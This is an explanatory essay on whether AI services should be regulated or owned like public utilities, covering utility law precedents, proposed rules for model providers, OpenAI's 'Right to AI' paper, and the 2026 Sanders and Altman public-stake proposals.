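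By then the case for one giant computer no longer held. Microchips made small machines better value than large ones, which reversed Grosch's law. Companies bought minicomputers, and from the late 1970s individuals bought personal computers. Bell Labs had left the Multics project in 1969, and Honeywell, which took over General Electric's computer business, canceled the project in 1985. Firms that rented out time on shared computers did good business through much of the 1970s, then lost most of it.

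Novaknown predicts the same fate for rented AI, with laptops taking over most of the work and data centers standing half empty. The precedent does show that a natural monopoly can disappear when the technology changes. A computing regulator who assumed in 1966 that Grosch's law would last would have planned for an industry that no longer existed twenty years later.

The success of personal computers is weaker evidence about what will happen to AI. People switched to personal computers because they were cheaper for the work people wanted to do, but data centers still produce tokens more cheaply than laptops, and the best models keep growing.

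Renting also came back, because companies' own machines sat idle much of the time and needed staff, and faster internet connections made distant computers practical. Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006, and the cloud has grown into a $168 billion-a-quarter business led by three companies. Customers pay for the capacity they use, as McCarthy expected, but they buy it from competing companies, and no utility commission sets the prices.

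## Whether calling AI a utility implies utility regulation or public ownership

No legislature has told a utility commission to set the price of computing, so none does. Altman's remark led people to ask whether a legislature should. They disagree partly because "utility" can mean a way of billing, a legal status or a publicly owned service.

### Three meanings of "utility"

Households pay for water and electricity by the amount they use, but billing this way places no special duty on the seller. In law, a public utility is a business that has special duties, such as serving everyone in its area at rates a commission approves. In everyday speech, a utility can also be a service that the government owns and runs.

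These meanings of "utility" overlap but are not the same, as Altman's two examples show. In the United States, about seven in ten electricity customers buy from investor-owned companies regulated by state commissions, while nearly nine in ten people on a community water system get their water from a publicly owned one.

Altman was talking about billing. In Rev's transcript, the sentence about the meter is part of an answer about how model providers earn money. He didn't mention approved rates or a duty to serve, and he objected to "central planning decisions" about scarce compute.

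About sixteen minutes later, Ogunlesi asked what he meant by autocratic and democratic AI. Altman said he believed in capitalism and thought governments "shouldn't interfere too much". But he called AI "one of those exceptional times" when society has a legitimate interest in a technology's effects. He didn't want companies or "a government" to impose their will on how people use it. He said the rules had to come from the people through the democratic process, and that companies like OpenAI were quickly moving into a "critical infrastructure role".

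The two positions fit together if voters decide what people may do with AI while the market decides who gets how much and at what price. Altman probably had that division in mind, since the limits he mentioned concerned readiness and harm, not price. But voters may not accept it. Elected legislatures chose to regulate the rates of railroads and power companies, and they could regulate OpenAI's prices too. Altman could argue that this would be a mistake, but he has conceded that society is entitled to decide.

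### How a business becomes a utility in American law

In 1871 Illinois set a maximum price for storing grain in Chicago's elevators, the warehouses that handled much of the Midwest's wheat on its way east. Nine firms controlled the elevators and set prices together. One of them, Munn and Scott, ignored the limit, and a court fined it $100. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on an old English doctrine that a private business "affected with a public interest" has to accept public control. He wrote that the elevator owners stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed.

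For decades afterwards, judges had to decide which other businesses belonged in that category. In the late 1920s the Supreme Court excluded ticket brokers, employment agencies and gasoline sellers, and struck down state laws that regulated their prices.

The Court gave up the exercise in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). A state board had fixed the retail price of milk at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving away the bread, and a court fined him. The Supreme Court upheld the price by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts conceded that the dairy industry was not a public utility in the usual sense and that the case involved no monopoly, but he wrote that there is "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest". A state may regulate prices in any industry if the law serves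 a proper purpose and is not arbitrary or discriminatory.

Under *Nebbia*, whether AI is a natural monopoly matters much more to whether regulating its price is wise than to whether the Constitution allows it. The main constitutional limit is that regulators may not set rates so low that they effectively confiscate the owners' property. Regulating what a model may write, unlike regulating its price, would raise free-speech questions.

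Today a business normally becomes a utility because a statute covers its line of work. Congress passed such statutes for telephone companies in 1934 and for interstate electricity sales in 1935, and state codes list services such as gas, water and local power. No such statute covers AI models. Courts can also treat a business as a common carrier, which has to serve all comers, but that depends on how the business operates and what the law provides, not on how its chief executive describes it.

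Calling a service a utility has little legal effect without a statute, as the dispute over home internet service shows. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission put broadband companies under rules written for telephone companies. It removed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, ruling that the statute classes broadband as a lightly regulated "information service", however much people depend on it. ChatGPT fits that category more easily than broadband does. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* acknowledges that nobody has successfully applied utility law to a new industry in decades.

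The state laws that do cover AI companies regulate safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. None of the three laws limits what a company may charge or requires it to accept a customer.

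### What utility rules would require of a model provider

Legislators can choose which rules of utility law to apply, and Sitaraman stresses that they never applied the same set to every industry. The most detailed proposal for AI is *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by the law professors Sitaraman and Narechania. Its rules would apply before any harm occurs, whereas an antitrust case requires someone to suffer the harm and then sue.

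A power company has a duty to serve, which means it must connect anyone in its area who pays and follows its rules. If OpenAI had the same duty, it would have needed a regulator's consent to close its $200 plan to new customers in September 2026. It would also have had to plan enough capacity, or ration by a scheme the regulator had approved in advance, as power companies do when electricity runs short. The duty would need exceptions, because a model provider has good reason to refuse someone who is using its model to break into computer networks. But a provider could abuse broad exceptions to exclude its competitors.

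Utility rules also limit when a company may cut customers off. Many states require a power company to give notice before disconnecting a household and forbid disconnections in the coldest weather. A similar rule for AI might require a provider to give a customer a warning, a reason and an appeal before closing an account. Providers also withdraw whole models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, subscribers protested so strongly that it restored the model within days. An interstate gas pipeline needs a regulator's permission to abandon a service, and a similar rule could require OpenAI to keep an old model available for a fixed period. That would help businesses that had built products on the model, but it would tie up chips that could run a better one.

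An equal-treatment rule would cause the most immediate trouble for the model companies. Under this rule, a company may sell to businesses that compete with its own products, but has to offer them the same terms. Sitaraman and Narechania note that the rule has to cover prices, since a company could otherwise agree to serve a rival but charge it a prohibitive price. Anthropic's subscribers pay much less per token in its own program, Claude Code, than independent coding programs pay at developer prices. A regulator would probably make Anthropic either open its subscription plans to those programs or show that its costs justify the difference.

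Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* gives Cursor as another example. Cursor lets its users choose among many companies' models, but it and xAI will have a reason to favor each other once they have the same owner. Equal treatment would still allow a discount for requests that can wait, because they are cheaper to serve. OpenAI's free access for 100,000 scientists would be harder to defend, unless the regulator approved it as a public benefit.

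Rate setting is what most people associate with utilities. According to an essay in American Affairs, commissioners fix electricity prices based on a company's "cost of service". They work out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

Suppose a model provider owns $40 billion of chips and data centers that wear out over five years, so its depreciation is $8 billion a year. It also spends $6 billion a year on power, staff and research and $1 billion on taxes. The commission allows a 10% return on the $40 billion, which is $4 billion. The company may then collect 8 + 6 + 1 + 4 = $19 billion a year. If it expects to sell 1,900 trillion tokens that year, the average price is $10 per million.

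This method could raise OpenAI's prices. The company spent more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a commission that accepted all its costs would have had to let its average price more than double, even without any profit. The commission could exclude some training spending, but it would then be deciding how good OpenAI's next model should be, which is close to the central planning that Altman objects to.

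Cost-based rates also reward companies for owning equipment, since companies earn a return on capital but not on rent. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated company may therefore invest more than it needs to. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so such rates would give it a reason to start buying data centers.

Britain tried to avoid these problems in 1984 by capping British Telecom's average price increase at three percentage points below inflation, which let the company keep any further savings. A similar cap on AI would depend on a forecast of how fast costs will fall. The price of a given level of ability falls far faster than the list price of a given model, so a cap based on the price of ability could bankrupt the provider, while one based on list prices would add little to what competition already does.

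Universal access means that people can get a service even if they are poor or expensive to reach. Sitaraman and Narechania explain that regulators have often limited competition to achieve it. A newcomer would otherwise take the profitable city customers and leave the established company with the costly rural ones. That reason for limiting competition hardly applies to AI, because answering a question from a farm costs no more than answering one from a city if the farm has internet access.

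The obstacle for AI is income, which a subsidy could address more directly. The federal Lifeline program cuts the phone or internet bill of most qualifying low-income households by up to $9.25 a month. At developer prices, that amount would pay for about 8,400 short chats with GPT-6 Luna, but only one 100-call agent task on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. Telephone companies have to let departing customers keep their numbers, and Sitaraman and Narechania want cloud companies to make it similarly easy to move work between them. For chatbots, an equivalent would be the right to take saved conversations and preferences to a competitor. Sitaraman and Narechania also suggest a more intrusive rule, under which competitors would train a shared model while each kept its own data. A leading company would then have to share improvements that came from its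 own customers.

Separation keeps a company out of a related business. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that a railroad with its own coal mines couldn't put other mine owners at a disadvantage. Sitaraman and Narechania would separate cloud computing from models and applications. They consider this easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would each have to choose between renting out computers and making AI. OpenAI would lose much less from that rule, but a rule separating models from applications would split ChatGPT from the models behind it.

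### The case for utility rules, and the objections

Sitaraman and Narechania base their case on the harm a few large companies could do to the businesses that depend on them. A cloud company can charge too much, make it expensive to leave, copy a customer's product or favor its own. Lower token prices don't solve this. If a startup pays a cloud company $4 for tokens that cost the company's own competing division $1, the startup still pays four times as much after both prices halve.

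Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) also supports utility rules. It compares AI models to electric infrastructure and emphasizes dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Such dangers are a good reason for safety rules but not for rate setting, because regulating the price of AI doesn't make its answers safer.

The simplest objection is that AI companies already compete. Chilson (2025), of the Abundance Institute, told a House subcommittee that the industry had "vibrant innovation and competition". Later events have largely supported this for AI models. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, and Chinese competitors helped push the price of basic AI lower than a commission likely would have. The objection is weaker for cloud computing, where three companies dominate and switching providers is expensive.

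*AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, goes further, arguing that some market power may be good for the industry. It cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a share of the 2025 Nobel prize for showing how the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate. If regulators limit those profits, companies may invest less in research, and customers could get higher prices and worse models.

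This is a strong argument against capping the price of a new model, since training costs billions of dollars and the model may lead the market for only a few months. It is weaker against equal treatment, which lets the company charge a high price as long as it charges rivals the same as its own products. Aghion's later research with colleagues also found that innovation tended to be greatest where competition was moderate, not where one company was dominant. Regulation can also encourage other businesses to invest. Sitaraman argues that they invest more when they can count on essential services at fair prices.

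Some opponents add that any restraint on American companies would help China. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) disagrees and recommends utility-style rules that prevent abuses of power, along with publicly owned computing, data and models. Whether a restraint would help China depends mainly on the rule. Long rate cases could delay an American company's next model, but requiring companies to let users move saved conversations would not.

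The objection with the most history behind it is that companies often end up controlling their regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, the federal board that controlled airline routes and fares from 1938 to 1978 admitted no new major airlines, although dozens applied.

Sitaraman and Narechania discuss a similar tool for AI: licenses that companies would need before entering parts of the market. They suggest that licensing could ensure safety and prevent wasteful investment. But it could also keep out new competitors like DeepSeek, and established companies would have reason to want difficult licensing conditions. Altman himself asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models.

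An essay from the Civitas Institute argues that officials and executives collude more easily when an industry has few companies. If so, regulators are least reliable in concentrated markets, where they are most needed. Sitaraman replies that critics sometimes see capture wherever a business benefits from regulation, although regulation is partly meant to help some businesses. Fair railroad rates, for example, were supposed to help the farmers who shipped grain. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to keep regulation from benefiting the railroad instead.

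A better protection is to choose rules that are hard to use against newcomers. Equal treatment and portability help small companies reach customers, whereas licenses and rate cases favor companies that can afford large legal departments. The evidence from 2026 supports requiring equal treatment from cloud companies but offers little support for setting token prices. The case for regulating model companies that sell to their own competitors falls between the two, because a startup can usually switch models but may lose weeks of work doing so.

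### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI had compared AI to electricity and water well before the summit, and in more political terms. Lehane (2025), who runs OpenAI's policy work, wrote in *To get AI right, it should be a right* that AI should be a basic building block of life, "akin to electricity or clean water", and that nobody should be "locked out of modern life" because they can't afford it. He wanted useful free tools to be widely available, and noted that most of OpenAI's users already had them. He did not mean that everyone should have the most advanced models.

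Lehane also wanted people to be able to switch providers easily and take their data with them, and criticized large technology companies that favor their own products. On these points he agreed with Sitaraman and Narechania. Such rules would mostly help OpenAI against Google, Apple and Microsoft, but portability would also make it easier for users to leave ChatGPT.

A right means little unless somebody has a duty to provide it. Power companies have a duty to serve, so a household can complain to a commission if the company refuses to connect it. Lehane doesn't say who would have to provide free AI if OpenAI closed its free tier. He does list things that governments should do, such as speeding up approvals for power plants and data centers and opening public data.

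OpenAI returned to the idea in a policy paper released on 6 April 2026, less than four weeks after the summit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund, a faster-acting safety net and quicker expansion of the electric grid among its proposals. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* says the paper's "Right to AI" section likens access to AI to literacy, electricity and the internet, and mentions schools, libraries and small businesses. It calls this a "radical reframing" because governments, rather than the market, would become responsible for making AI affordable.

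Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, accused OpenAI of seeking public money for private gain. He pointed out that OpenAI's paper asks governments to consider subsidizing access for poorer communities, then moves straight to tax credits and subsidies for the energy projects that AI companies need. He wrote that those communities already bear the most direct costs of data centers.

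Salvaggio also compared the paper with what OpenAI had done in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and would have created a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. Two years later OpenAI's paper recommended audits, incident reports and wider access to AI. Salvaggio acknowledged that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state rather than Congress making the rules.

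The charge that OpenAI wants public money without public duties is partly right. By Salvaggio's own account, the paper includes some duties, such as audits, and supports higher taxes on capital gains. But those safety rules and general taxes differ from the traditional utility bargain, in which a company gets a protected market and reliable returns in exchange for limits on its prices and a duty to serve.

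If the government subsidized AI at $20 a month for each of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools, it would spend $12 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If schools could spend the subsidy with any provider, OpenAI would at least have to compete for the money.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses.

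### Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake

Utility regulation leaves a company privately owned, but Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own half of each of the largest American AI companies. He described the plan on 1 June 2026 and introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock into a national fund. Companies such as Google that also have other businesses would have to split off their AI operations first.

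A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares, with the power to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests paying out 5% of that a year, a little over $1,000 for each American. OpenAI loses money, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its early payments.

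Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI companies built their products from other people's work. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes him telling the Senate that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth must benefit humanity. This is a more developed version of a common complaint after Altman's remark, that OpenAI was selling people their own work.

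Drug companies and engineering firms also rely on knowledge they didn't create, and the public normally takes its share by taxing their profits. Sanders could reply that AI companies copied the works themselves, often without permission, whereas an engineer only learns from a textbook. Even so, the proposed fund wouldn't pay people according to what they contributed. An American novelist whose books trained a model would get the same payment as an American who wrote nothing, and a novelist in Kenya whose books were also used would get nothing. The argument supports some payment from AI companies, but not specifically half their stock or a payment only to Americans.

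Sanders also wants control, which is his stronger reason for choosing 50%. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Todd Tucker, who thinks the money matters less than "greater democratic control" over a disruptive technology. Public shareholders with half the votes could block a dangerous project, which a tax on profits would not let them do.

Owning half of OpenAI would not make ChatGPT a public service like a city's waterworks. Customers would still pay for what they use, and the commission would have to choose between lower prices for them and larger payments from the fund. Sitaraman and Narechania's "public option", a government cloud service that would compete with private ones at a set price, is closer to a waterworks or a public library.

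### Altman's 5% and Trump's "partnership"

Altman asked to meet Sanders the week the senator described his plan. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* that Altman said he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support 50%. He offered to work with Sanders on the general idea and called the conversation "great". Sanders's spokesman said Altman did not commit to any of the senator's main points, which included public decision-making power.

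Altman reportedly raised public ownership with Trump as early as the beginning of 2025. By July 2026 he was proposing that every leading American AI company give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion. That is about $125 of stock per American, which would pay about $6 a year at the 5% payout that Sanders's office assumes. Contributions from other companies would increase the payment, but it would remain far below $1,000.

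Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, observed that donating a small stake before selling shares to the public would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it political goodwill. Neither Altman nor Sanders had settled how payments would reach households under their plans. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, told Nolan that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to use a separate entity.

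President Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June he told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in the companies and would then like AI better. He also said his voters' economic views "aren't that far apart" from those of Sanders's supporters. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution here means giving people assets at the start instead of taxing the companies' income and sharing it later. The administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.

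### Whether an owner can regulate well

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, joked that he could almost support the Sanders plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public, but he opposed government ownership. According to Ma, Sacks warned that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to a central government AI that rewrote history, watched citizens and made their benefits depend on approved behavior. He expected conservatives to be its targets.

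Sacks's fear applies much more to a controlling stake than to a 5% stake without voting rights. The Senate would have to approve the members of Sanders's commission, which would offer some protection, though one party can control both the Senate and the presidency. Governments can also pressure AI companies without owning them. In June 2026 the Trump administration decided which customers could use OpenAI's newest model, though it owned no part of the company.

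Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argued that a government with half the shares would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Officials might find it hard to let a company collapse when every household expected a check from it, even though Altman has denied that OpenAI wanted government guarantees. Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, the companies, not the government, would bear the loss. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

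A government with shares also has to choose between protecting the public and protecting its investment. A safety rule that reduced the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10% would cost the public $700 billion on paper. Even a small stake creates some conflict. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The 5% proposal became public only days after Washington had delayed the release of an OpenAI model.

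Evidence from existing utilities suggests that the worry is justified. In 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke federal clean-air or drinking-water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalize them. The comparison is imperfect because the fund would not run the AI companies from day to day. Having one body hold the shares and another oversee the safety rules would help, but the owner and the regulator were usually already separate in the cases Konisky and Teodoro studied.

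Analysts quoted by The Center Square raised the more practical objection that a 50% tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The risk is credible for future companies, since founders could start them in London or Toronto. Existing companies would find it harder to escape a tax on stock they already had, though they would probably challenge it in court.

By the autumn, none of these plans had produced a public stake in OpenAI or Anthropic:

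| Proposal | Public's share | Public's votes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50%, compulsory | Half | Introduced on 18 June; not law |
| Altman's fund | 5% of each leading company, voluntary | Undecided | "Very preliminary" talks in July |
| Trump's "partnership" | No figure given | Undecided | Trump said "I might" in an interview published on 1 October |
| Public cloud service | Government owns the service | Not applicable | California is planning a computing cluster under SB 53 |

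*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies in an interview and repeated his opposition to regulating them. Trump also said the government had made about $60 billion from its Intel stake. Altman's plan depends on every leading company taking part, but Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and he would have to reintroduce it.
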